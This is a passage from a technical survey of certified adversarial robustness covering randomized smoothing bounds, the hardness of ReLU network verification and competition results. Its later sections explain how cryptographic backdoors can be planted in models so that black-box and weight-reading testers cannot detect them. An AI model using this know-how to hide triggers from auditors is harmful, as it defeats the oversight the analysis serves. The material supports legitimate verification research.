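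The vote also changes slowly with x, however erratic f is. If s(x) is the share of noisy copies that receive a given label, Φ⁻¹(s(x)) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. The exponential grid bound applies to Lipschitz scores too, but that tester had to give an answer for a whole region, however close the score came to zero. Smoothing certifies only a radius set by the margin at x. If 60 percent of the noisy copies agree, that radius is 0.25σ, and the certificate doesn't cover what g does beyond it.

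The random noise in Sutton and colleagues' tests rarely crossed a nearby boundary because its total length was only a few times that of the attack. Smoothing instead uses noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, so a share 1 − Φ(R/σ) of the noisy copies cross a flat boundary at distance R, whatever the dimension.

The total length of such noise is about σ√d, where d is the number of values in the input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5, the noise has a length of about 194, while the certified radius at p = 0.99 is 1.16. The base classifier must therefore recognise the photograph under noise about 167 times as long as the largest attack the certificate covers.

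### How far n samples can reach

In the best case all n noisy copies receive the same label. As for a clean test record, we then get the lower confidence bound on p by solving pⁿ = α. The largest radius that n samples can certify is therefore

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound on p is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ, even if f gives the same label to every possible input. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but the exact formula gives more than twice that.

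| Radius | Share of noisy copies that may get another label | Samples needed if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1 in 6 | 40 |
| 2σ | 1 in 44 | 301 |
| 3σ | 1 in 741 | 5,114 |
| 4σ | 1 in 31,600 | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 1 in 3.5 million | 24 million |
| 6σ | 1 in 1 billion | 7 billion |

The share in the middle column is 1 − Φ(R/σ), which shrinks roughly like exp(−R²/2σ²). The number of samples therefore grows roughly like exp(R²/2σ²). In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds. At that speed, certifying a radius of 5σ would take about seven hours, and 6σ about three months.

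Adaptive sampling saves queries mainly on inputs that are far from the threshold. For example, a target radius of 3σ requires p to be at least 0.99865. If p were that large, the probability that three or more of the first ten noisy copies get another label would be below one in 3 million, so a tester who sees this result can skip the other 99,990 queries. But a tester who checks the results repeatedly has more chances to be misled, so the confidence bounds must hold at all sample sizes at once.

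*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) builds such bounds. One version updates the bound only when the number of samples reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and allots an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)) to the update at 2^k samples, so that the probabilities add up to α. Another version uses a betting argument. Voráček proves that the method's sample complexity is optimal up to a constant factor.

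None of this makes 5σ easy to certify. A base classifier whose p is just below the required value produces 24 million agreeing copies with probability 0.001, so a procedure that certified after noticeably fewer would be wrong too often. Voráček also gives the best possible confidence interval for a fixed sample size, which uses an extra random number. When all 100,000 copies agree, a mid-range value of that number raises the limit from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

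The certificate can also be wrong, with probability α. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a deterministic alternative, argues that even an error rate below 0.1 percent makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. The first point has some force, since a service that certifies a million inputs at α = 0.001 may issue up to about 1,000 false certificates. But the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Cutting α from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the number of samples needed for a given radius or, if the number of samples stays at 100,000, lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

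### The price in accuracy

A larger σ increases every radius in the table without any extra queries, but the noise also obscures more of each image. Cohen and colleagues measured the effect on 500 ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Within a radius of 1, an adversary can change one colour value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

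| Radius | σ, as published | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The row for radius 2 can't be right as published, because 100,000 samples at σ = 0.5 can certify a radius of at most 1.91. The 19 percent probably belongs to σ = 1, where the accuracy without an attack is 44 percent. These figures are from 2019, so they illustrate the trade-off, not what current models achieve. According to *LipNeXt*, researchers have since improved the results by using diffusion models to remove the noise before classification.

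Some such help is usually necessary. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the certificate depends on p alone, so it is valid for any unmodified classifier. But a classifier trained only on clean images tends to have a low p. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) finds that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet drops sharply when the base classifier is trained without noise. An outsider who adds noise to the inputs of somebody else's model will therefore get valid certificates, but often for very small radii.

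*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes smoothing as the state of the art in certification because it works on large networks of any design. It puts the usual number of queries per input in the tens or hundreds of thousands, while *LipNeXt* puts it at thousands to tens of thousands. At 100,000 queries each, certifying the 738 inputs that suffice to estimate the robust loss to within five percentage points takes 73.8 million queries.

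Ordinary predictions also require a vote, though a much smaller one. With 100 noisy copies per photograph, Cohen and colleagues made each prediction in 0.15 seconds and reached 65 percent accuracy at σ = 0.25. Their procedure gives no answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12 percent of photographs when they used 100 copies and 1 percent when they used 10,000.

An adversary can exploit this by moving an input almost to the edge of its certified ball, where the winning label may have barely more than half the votes. The classifier then often abstains, even though the certificate is correct. A defender can avoid this by relying on less than the full radius. If x is certified to radius 3σ and an adversary moves it by 2σ, the right label still has at least Φ(1), or 84 percent, of the votes, and 100 noisy copies are almost always enough for the classifier to return it.

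### Small changes to every pixel

All these radii measure straight-line distance, or the ℓ2 norm. The ℓq norm of a change δ is (|δ₁|^q + … + |δ_d|^q)^(1/q). As q grows, it approaches the largest change to any single value, which is the ℓ∞ norm. Much of the research on adversarial pictures uses ℓ∞ and lets the adversary change every colour value by up to 8 or 16 steps out of 255.

Changing every value by r produces a straight-line distance of r√d, so a certificate for an ℓ2 radius of R covers an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. Three papers from 2020 examined whether a different kind of noise could certify a larger ℓ∞ radius. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered noise drawn independently for each value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that the certifiable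 ℓq radius for q > 2 shrinks at least as fast as d^(1/q − 1/2), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞.

The proof is short for two labels and the ℓ∞ norm. Let x be the origin and let S be the sum of the d noise values, which has variance dσ². Suppose the base classifier adds up the input's values and changes its label when the total exceeds s, where s is chosen so that S stays below it with probability p. If the adversary raises every value by slightly more than s/d, the total rises by slightly more than s. Because S is symmetric around 0, more than half of the noisy copies then have totals above s, and the vote changes. The certifiable radius is therefore at most s/d.

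Chebyshev's inequality limits s. It gives 1 − p ≤ dσ²/(2s²), so s is at most σ√d/√(2(1 − p)), and the radius satisfies

r ≤ σ/√(2d(1 − p)).

For Gaussian noise, S is Gaussian, so s is exactly σ√d·Φ⁻¹(p) and the limit is σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d, the same radius that the ℓ2 certificate gives. The next table applies the formulas to a CIFAR-10 image and an ImageNet image, with p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, and gives the radii in steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

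| Noise | 3,072 values | 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, certified ℓ∞ radius | 5.4 | 0.76 |
| Any independent noise, upper limit | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| Uniform noise, upper limit | 0.14 | 0.003 |

For the photograph, Gaussian noise can't certify even a one-step change. A separate theorem by Kumar and colleagues gives the limit for uniform noise, which holds for every p.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence. They asked how much noise a scheme needs if it must certify an ℓ∞ radius of r whenever the winning label leads by more than a fraction δ of the votes, for every possible base classifier. Such noise must look nearly the same after any permitted shift, so it has to spread widely in many perpendicular directions at once. Its average variance per value is at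 least

(r²·d/800)·(1 − δ)/δ².

For 8 steps and a lead of half the votes, the noise must have a standard deviation of at least 22 steps on the CIFAR-10 picture and 155 steps on the photograph.

Blum and colleagues conclude that in high dimensions the noise eventually dominates the image and makes the smoothed classifier trivial. The theorem does not show that the classifier becomes trivial. Independent noise of 155 steps obscures any single value, but the average of all 150,528 values is still accurate to within about 0.4 steps. The loss of accuracy depends on whether large shapes or fine detail determine the label.

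Cohen and colleagues had already noted that pictures with higher resolution can tolerate more noise. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224 by 224 picture into a 56 by 56 one and divides independent noise by four. If the smaller picture is recognisable at σ = 0.5, the larger one is recognisable at σ = 2. Both σ and √d are then four times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius doesn't shrink. The factor of 1/√d therefore applies when σ stays fixed, as it largely has in experiments. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* that certified ℓ2 radii are similar on datasets with small and large pictures, which means the ℓ∞ radii shrink.

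Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) prove the broadest of the 2020 results in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. The same rate holds for any scheme that uses only the probability p and keeps far-apart inputs distinguishable after smoothing, even if the noise distribution varies arbitrarily from one input to another. They call the distinguishability requirement very mild. Under ℓ∞, though, two pictures that differ greatly in just one colour value count as far apart, and a useful classifier doesn't need to distinguish them.

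### Attempts to get past the limit

The best noise depends on the adversary. When the limit is on the sum of all changes (the ℓ1 norm), Yang and colleagues found that uniform noise in a cube works best. With 100,000 samples per input, it certified 55 percent of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 25 percent at a radius of 4, compared with 48 and 14 percent for the earlier method. Training f to give stable answers under noise raised the uniform-noise figures to 60 and 39 percent. Uniform noise does worst in the ℓ∞ table above. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, none of their alternatives can beat Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor as the dimension grows.

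Another approach is to measure more than p about the base classifier f. From p we know how often f gives noisy copies another label, but not where those copies lie. In the worst case they lie beyond a flat boundary, which both short and long noise vectors can cross. Li and colleagues therefore take a second set of samples using only the shorter vectors. If f never changes its label on those samples, the flat boundary is ruled out and the certified radius can be larger.

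They prove that, for large d, this method certifies a radius of at least 0.02σ√d when f makes no errors on a fixed share of the shortest noise vectors. The proof requires noise whose length varies more than that of Gaussian noise. The guaranteed radius is 1.1σ for inputs with 3,072 values, which is less than ordinary smoothing can reach, and 7.8σ for inputs with 150,528 values. The guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is 0.02σ in any large dimension, or about 2.5 steps of 1/255 at σ = 0.5.

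The theorem assumes that both probabilities are known exactly, but a finite sample can only estimate them. If f does make errors on short noise vectors, the method remains valid but certifies less. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the method certified larger radii than earlier methods with 100,000 samples, but the steady growth that the theory predicts appeared with 200,000 to 800,000 samples. Yang and colleagues report that an older method that collects many more statistics about f is 100 times slower than ordinary smoothing.

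A defender can also reduce the dimension before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects the input onto a lower-dimensional space, which removes features that carry little information but that an adversary could exploit. Changes in the discarded directions then don't affect the vote, so the certified region extends much further in those directions. But this requires the discarded information to be unimportant for the label. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead splits the input into two smaller images, smooths each one separately and derives an ℓ2 radius for the original input.

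Choosing σ separately for each input would allow less noise where the adversary can make only small changes and more noise elsewhere. But the proof compares votes at x and x + δ under the same noise, and an adversary could move the input to a point where σ is different. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region. It reports good results at both small and large radii, which a single σ can't provide, with modest extra computation.

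## What changes when the verifier can read the weights?

A tester who has a model's weights can compute its output on any input without sending a query. The query bounds in the earlier sections no longer apply, because they depend on how little each answer reveals about a hidden function, and the weights determine the function completely. The tester is still limited by computing time. Running the network on all 10^20 cells of Nesterov's grid would take thousands of years, so the weights help only if the tester can use them to avoid trying inputs one by one.

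ReLU networks offer an obvious way to do this. A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear, and finding its worst output over a box of inputs is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the same observation about networks with no on-off units.

A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has 2^100 conceivable on-off patterns, but few of them can occur if the network has few inputs. Each unit switches on or off across a hyperplane in the input space. With two inputs, these hyperplanes are lines, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, so the tester solves at most 5,051 linear programs, one for each piece. With ten inputs, there can be about 19 trillion pieces.

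### A formula written as a network

Even a method that avoids going through the pieces can't verify every ReLU network in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved this in *Reluplex* (2017) by showing that deciding whether some permitted input gives a forbidden output is NP-complete. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof of "yes", and here the proof is the failing input. "Complete" means that every other question in NP can be quickly rewritten as this one.

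Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. The problem 3-SAT asks whether the variables of a formula can be set to true or false so that all its clauses hold. Each clause joins up to three variables, or their negations, with "or". Take the clauses "x₁ or x₂", "not x₁ or not x₂" and "x₁ or not x₂", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU unit per clause outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds:

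V = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Only x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 satisfies all three clauses, and it gives V = 0. If we add the clause "not x₁ or x₂", with the unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂), none of the four assignments satisfies the formula, and V is 1 at each. But the network's inputs can also be fractions, and at x₁ = x₂ = 1/2 all four units output 0, so the network would seem to have a solution that the formula doesn't.

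To prevent this, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses the expression xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1). For xᵢ between 0 and 1, it equals the distance from xᵢ to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, so it is 0 only at those two values. Adding this penalty for each variable gives a score T that is 0 exactly where the formula holds. T reaches 0 at (1, 0) with three clauses but never falls below 1 with all four. A verifier that can decide whether T is always above 0 can therefore decide whether the formula has a solution.

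The network has one hidden unit per clause and two per variable, so it is about as large as the formula. A formula with two variables is easy to check by hand, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for long formulas with three variables per clause.

*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that several versions of the problem of ruling out failures are co-NP-complete. A verifier can quickly confirm that a given input causes a failure, but no one knows how to write a short proof of safety for every safe network.

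### Approximate answers, few inputs and few layers

A tester might accept a safe radius somewhat smaller than the true one, but *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng et al., 2018) proves that even this can be hard to find. The paper measures the size of a change by the sum of the absolute changes to all input values. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find the size of the smallest harmful change to within a factor of 0.99·ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

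Weng and colleagues' hard networks may have any number of layers, but Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that verification remains hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. This holds for any region the tester checks, as long as it contains some small ball.

A small number of inputs might still help, because it limits the number of linear pieces. A network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of n units each has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces. With one hidden layer and five inputs, ten times as many units can mean 100,000 times as many pieces. An algorithm's running time would grow much more slowly with n if d affected only a separate factor, such as 2^d, and the power of n stayed fixed. Froese and colleagues found such an algorithm for the related problem of deciding whether a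 single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Its running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that verification has no such algorithm under standard assumptions. They rewrote the problem of finding k people who all know each other in a large group as the question of whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output. The network's number of inputs, d, grows only in proportion to k. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. If this is true, finding the k people takes time with k in the exponent, so verification takes time with d in the exponent. Going through all the linear pieces is then essentially the best method in the worst case.

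The same result implies that no efficient algorithm can approximate a network's largest output to within any factor. An approximation would have to be 0 when the largest output is 0 and positive when it is positive, so computing one would solve the original problem.

Verification is NP-hard even for a network with a single input, provided the network has enough layers. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a truth assignment in the base-4 digits of one number, using 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, true, false, true becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125. However, this construction requires unlimited precision. A 64-bit floating-point number can hold about 26 of these digits, and a computer can try all 67 million assignments of 26 variables in seconds. If the input is a 32-bit number, the tester can run the network on all 4.3 billion values.

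### What verifiers solve in practice

These theorems are about the worst network of a given size, but complete verifiers finish quickly on many trained networks. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves a property or finds an input that violates it. It first computes the range of values that can reach each ReLU unit. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit is always on or always off. The verifier replaces the remaining, undecided units with linear bounds and checks whether these bounds prove the property. If they don't, it splits one undecided unit into its on and off cases and repeats the process for each. With 20 undecided units there are at most about a million cases, however many other units the network has.

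Since 2020, an annual competition has compared such tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks, obtained on one rented machine with a single graphics processor.

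| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| SAT ReLU (3-SAT formulas as networks) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | about 100 seconds | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80% |
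| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden units in six layers, so the formula gives about 10^51 linear pieces. Yet α,β-CROWN took only 1.5 to 2.4 seconds on each of the first ten benchmark problems. The original verification runs on this benchmark took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

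The SAT ReLU results are consistent with the hardness theorem, because formulas with at most 100 variables are small for modern 3-SAT solvers. The VGG-16 result is weak evidence about large networks in general, because it covers only 18 problems, some of which let the adversary change just one pixel. On the other hand, the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems exclude images that a simple method could already certify, so the share solved would be higher on an unfiltered set of images.

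Verification can also be slow for networks trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 problems across six such networks. For one network, it timed out on 14 percent of the problems.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how it computes its function as well as on the function itself. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more of its units are undecided but its outputs stay the same. This makes the same property harder to prove, although the two best tools still solved all 120 problems in the ReluSplitter benchmark.

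The vision transformer benchmark also shows a weakness in the competition. The tool ACT reported that all 200 problems were safe, while no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they found an attack, so a tool that wrongly called everything safe would probably lose no points. They acknowledge that this version of the benchmark may not reveal such errors.

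### A failure locked with a digital signature

Trained networks are often easier to verify than the worst case, but someone who wants to hide a failure can deliberately build a hard case. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows how to do this with cryptography. The hidden failure is called a backdoor, and its maker can switch it on with a trigger.

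One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the matching private key can feasibly sign a new message. The backdoored model treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model returns the label its maker wants. Otherwise it returns exactly what the original model would.

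A tester who finds an input on which the two models differ has therefore forged a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, an efficient tester who can only query the models has a negligible chance of telling them apart. Secure schemes exist if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist, and this is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography. A signature of a few hundred bits fits in the last bits of a small photograph's 3,072 colour values. The maker can then turn almost any picture into a trigger by changing some of these values by one step out of 255, so the robust loss is close to 100 percent even though the model passes every ordinary test.

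An efficient black-box certifier that never approves the backdoored model must also refuse the original, even if the original is perfectly robust, because both give the same answers to its queries. Srivastava's random trigger sets have a similar effect, but their hash function needs m random coefficients to withstand m queries, whereas a signature check of fixed size withstands any feasible number.

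In Theorem 7.3, Srivastava aims for a similar result using a trapdoor one-way function f, which only the holder of a secret can invert. Each input is a pair (x, π), and it is a trigger if f(π) = x. Whoever supplies the deployment inputs chooses x at random and uses the secret to find π, so every deployment input is a trigger. In testing, a random pair of n-bit strings is a trigger with probability 2^−n. This construction can make the test and deployment inputs differ in a way that the adaptive theorem couldn't.

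The theorem holds only if the tester can't compute f, as Srivastava acknowledges, because a tester who can compute it can choose any π and calculate a trigger x = f(π). A tester who can read the weights can compute f, because the model has to compute it to recognise its triggers. Signatures give the maker more protection. A tester who reads the weights might notice the signature check, but still couldn't produce a trigger, because the model contains only the public key.

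Even without access to the weights, the theorem needs a stronger assumption than the one it states. A one-way function is guaranteed to be hard to invert only at random outputs, but the tester can choose x. For example, textbook RSA, a trapdoor function, raises π to a fixed power and takes a remainder, so it maps 1 to 1 for every key. A tester who submits the pair (1, 1) has found a trigger without knowing f. The security definition for signatures rules out this attack because it covers messages that the attacker chooses.

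### A failure that readers of the weights can't detect

Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors also constructed backdoors that remain hidden from someone who reads the weights. These backdoors work only for particular training methods, such as random Fourier features, which draws random vectors g and shifts b, computes features of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)), and trains only a linear classifier on top of them.

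An honest developer draws each g from a Gaussian distribution, while a dishonest one chooses a secret vector s and draws each g so that g·s is close to a half-integer, such as 2.5 or −0.5. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses its sign. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of these cosines, so it also changes sign and the model returns the other label.

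In every direction perpendicular to s, the vectors still look Gaussian. Distinguishing them from honestly sampled ones without knowing s is a problem called continuous learning with errors, and the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve it. The dishonest developer does the rest of the training honestly, so even the full weights and training data don't reveal the backdoor. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, under a different assumption.

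An efficient certifier that reads the weights and training data and never approves a backdoored model must refuse almost every honest model trained by this method, including any that are robust. If it approved 10 percent of honest models, its approvals would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which contradicts the theorem.

The proof doesn't extend to networks whose developers train every layer, because it depends on a first layer that keeps its random starting values. It also depends on the developer choosing those values, since a dishonest developer couldn't align them with a secret vector if they came from a public source of random numbers. Even where detection is infeasible, a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it.

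### Probes that detect triggers

Srivastava's Theorem 8.3 is more optimistic about access to a model's internals. It considers a probe, a program that reads the internal computations and flags inputs that it takes to be triggers. If the probe flags a share α₁ of the triggers and correctly leaves a share α₀ of the other inputs unflagged, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. The theorem states that

m ≥ 18·ln(12/η)/(γ²·ε_R²)

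inputs from deployment, and as many from the test distribution, are enough to estimate the average loss in deployment to within ε_R with probability 1 − η. If α₀ and α₁ are both 0.9, an estimate within five percentage points at 95 percent confidence takes 61,658 inputs of each kind.

The black-box testers in Srivastava's other theorems had no deployment inputs. A tester who has them and can judge the model's answers needs only 738 of them to reach the same accuracy without a probe, by Hoeffding's inequality. A probe could be useful if judging the answers is too expensive, but the method then has to learn the loss on triggers from the test distribution. If triggers never occur there, the tester gets no information about that loss, even with a perfect probe. The number of inputs in the theorem doesn't depend on how often triggers occur in testing, so that number can't be right in general.

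The correction for the probe's mistakes is also wrong. Suppose 10 percent of inputs are triggers in both testing and deployment, the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, and α₀ and α₁ are again 0.9. The probe then flags 18 percent of inputs, and only half of those are triggers, so the average loss on flagged inputs is 0.5. On unflagged inputs it is 0.012. Srivastava's formula for the loss on triggers gives

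(0.9·0.5 − 0.1·0.012)/0.8 ≈ 0.56,

when the true value is 1. For the other inputs it gives a loss of −0.05, which is impossible. Together, these produce an estimated average loss of 1.2 percent, compared with a true value of 10 percent, and more data wouldn't help.

The proof weights the two averages by the shares of flagged and unflagged inputs, but the formula mistakenly omits these weights. A correct formula exists, but it divides by the trigger rate, so the number of inputs needed rises again as triggers become rarer.

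### Proofs supplied by the model's maker

A model's maker can save the tester some of the work by supplying a proof that the model has no failures in a region. When a complete verifier finds no failure, it has divided the problem into cases and ruled out a failure in each one. The maker can publish the list of cases with the linear bounds that settle them. The tester can then check the list with simple arithmetic, without trusting the maker or the maker's software. No such proof can exist for a backdoored model that has failures in the region, but an honest maker may also be unable to provide one, because the list can be exponentially long.

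Ladner and colleagues name proofs of this kind as a long-term goal for the competition. The proofs would also guard against errors in the verifiers. In 2026, the fourth-place verifier, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

In an interactive proof, the verifier asks random questions that the prover can't predict. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2021) applies this idea to learning. The verifier checks whether a model's ordinary error is close to the lowest achievable by any model in a given class. For one class of VC dimension d, verification takes on the order of √d labeled examples, while learning takes on the order of d. For another class, verification takes almost as many examples as learning.

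Mutreja and Shafer later proved, in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, that the verifier always needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples, where ε is the permitted gap in error. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is a million examples, compared with 100 million for learning. These protocols, like Couteau and colleagues' audits, check average behavior over inputs. A model with a signature backdoor would pass them because almost no random input carries a valid signature.

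In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train a model to prove each of its answers to a fixed verifier, which rejects wrong answers on every input, including those with a backdoor trigger. One of their examples is the greatest common divisor. If the model answers 21 for 252 and 105, it can add the equation 5·105 − 2·252 = 21. The verifier checks the equation and that 21 divides both numbers. The equation implies that any common divisor of 252 and 105 also divides 21, so no larger one exists. A backdoor could still make the model fail to answer, but it couldn't get a wrong answer accepted. The method requires a task whose answers have proofs that a program can check, and photograph labels usually don't have such proofs.

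## Do the lower bounds apply to a defender who trains the model?

A defender can use machine learning to search a finished model for failures, to build a model that has few of them, or to build a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The bounds on certification apply in full to the search tool. They don't apply to a defender who builds the model, but other lower bounds set a minimum on the data and computation that robust training needs. A detector is a classifier, so some of the limits on robust classification apply to it in a weaker form.

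### Search tools that learn where to look

A trained search tool is an adaptive algorithm, so its chance of finding a randomly placed trigger is at most mε, however much data and computing went into its training. Training helps only if it gives the tool a good guess about where the failures are.

Suppose a model fails on exactly one input, the trigger, and we can assign each input a probability of being the trigger. Until the search succeeds, the tool's queries again follow a fixed list, and the chance that the list contains the trigger is the sum of the probabilities of the inputs on it. A search with m queries therefore succeeds with probability at most the sum of the m largest probabilities, and a tool reaches this maximum by querying the most likely inputs first.

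For example, if the trigger is equally likely to be any of 2^40 strings (about 1.1 trillion), finding it with 95 percent probability takes about 1 trillion queries, or 33 years at 1,000 queries a second. If training correctly narrows the candidates to 2^20, finding the trigger takes about a million queries, or 17 minutes.

The shortlist saves queries only if it contains the trigger. If there is an 80 percent chance that it does, the tool has an 80 percent chance of finding the trigger in the first million queries. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the tool must also search three-quarters of all the other strings, which takes another 825 billion queries.

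Narrowing 2^40 candidate triggers to a shortlist of 2^20 takes 20 bits of information about the trigger. Running the target model can't provide this information, because each pass rules out only one string. The defender has to get it from failures in other models, from the weights, or from knowledge of how triggers arise. The shortlist gives no advantage against an attacker who draws the trigger at random, or who knows the shortlist and avoids it. A defender who can alter the model may not need to find the trigger.

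### Choosing a model that is easy to check

The 10^95 queries for a ball hidden in 100 dimensions are necessary only if the model might contain such a ball. A half-space classifier can't contain one, and certifying it over a diamond takes 201 queries. A developer can avoid the certification bounds by choosing a model from a suitable class, or by smoothing a model from any class.

The choice of model class may reduce accuracy if no model in the class fits the task well. The developer must still find a robust model with limited examples and time.

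### One example or hundreds

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust training can take many more examples than ordinary training, whatever the algorithm. In their main model, each input has d coordinates and comes from one of two Gaussian distributions, one for each label, centred at θ and −θ. The coordinates of θ are drawn from a standard Gaussian, and each coordinate of an input has noise with a standard deviation σ on the order of d^(1/4). The adversary may change every coordinate of an input by up to ε.

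With d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, a learner can use one example from the first cloud as a list of weights w and label a new input x by the sign of w·x. For inputs from the first cloud, this score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the learner mislabels fewer than one in 1,000 unperturbed inputs.

But the weights are mostly noise, and their average size is 4.07. An adversary who shifts each input value by 0.5 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by about 20,300, so the classifier mislabels almost every input. Averaging ten examples removes much of the noise. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 7,500, and the robust loss is below 1 percent.

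The lower bound holds because an adversary with enough room can remove everything the learner knows from an input. After n examples, the learner's best guess at a coordinate of θ is typically about √n/σ in size, if n is much smaller than σ². Suppose no guess is larger than ε. The adversary can subtract all the guesses from inputs in the first cloud and add them to inputs in the second. Given what the learner knows, the two clouds now look identical, and no classifier can do better than a coin toss. The largest of d guesses is about √(2·ln d) times the typical size, so the attack works up to about

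n = ε²σ²/(2·ln d)

examples, which grows as √d/ln d for fixed ε.

In the example with 10,000 values, the bound is less than one example, so it's trivial. With 100 million values and σ = 50, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but by this argument robust learning needs more than about 17, and averaging needs about 500. The theorem shows that the number of examples needed for robust learning grows with dimension, but the bound is weak for pictures of ordinary size.

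The lower bound also counts only labeled examples. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust loss into an accuracy part and a stability part. The stability part depends on whether the model's own label changes for nearby inputs, so a developer can reduce it with unlabeled data. In the two-cloud problem, a developer can find the line through the two centres from unlabeled inputs, and needs labels only to tell which class is at which end. Zhai and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabeled data, robust learning there can be almost as easy as ordinary learning.

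The type of data matters too. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose values are all 1 or −1, which resemble black-and-white pictures of digits. If the adversary changes each value by less than 1, rounding to 1 or −1 restores the original input, and one example is again enough. A learner limited to linear classifiers can't round, and still needs more examples as the dimension grows.

In experiments from 2018, a network trained against attacks fitted its CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly but correctly classified only 47 percent of new images under attack. That gap is consistent with a shortage of data, although the experiments don't show how many images would have closed it.

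### When the robust model lies outside the class

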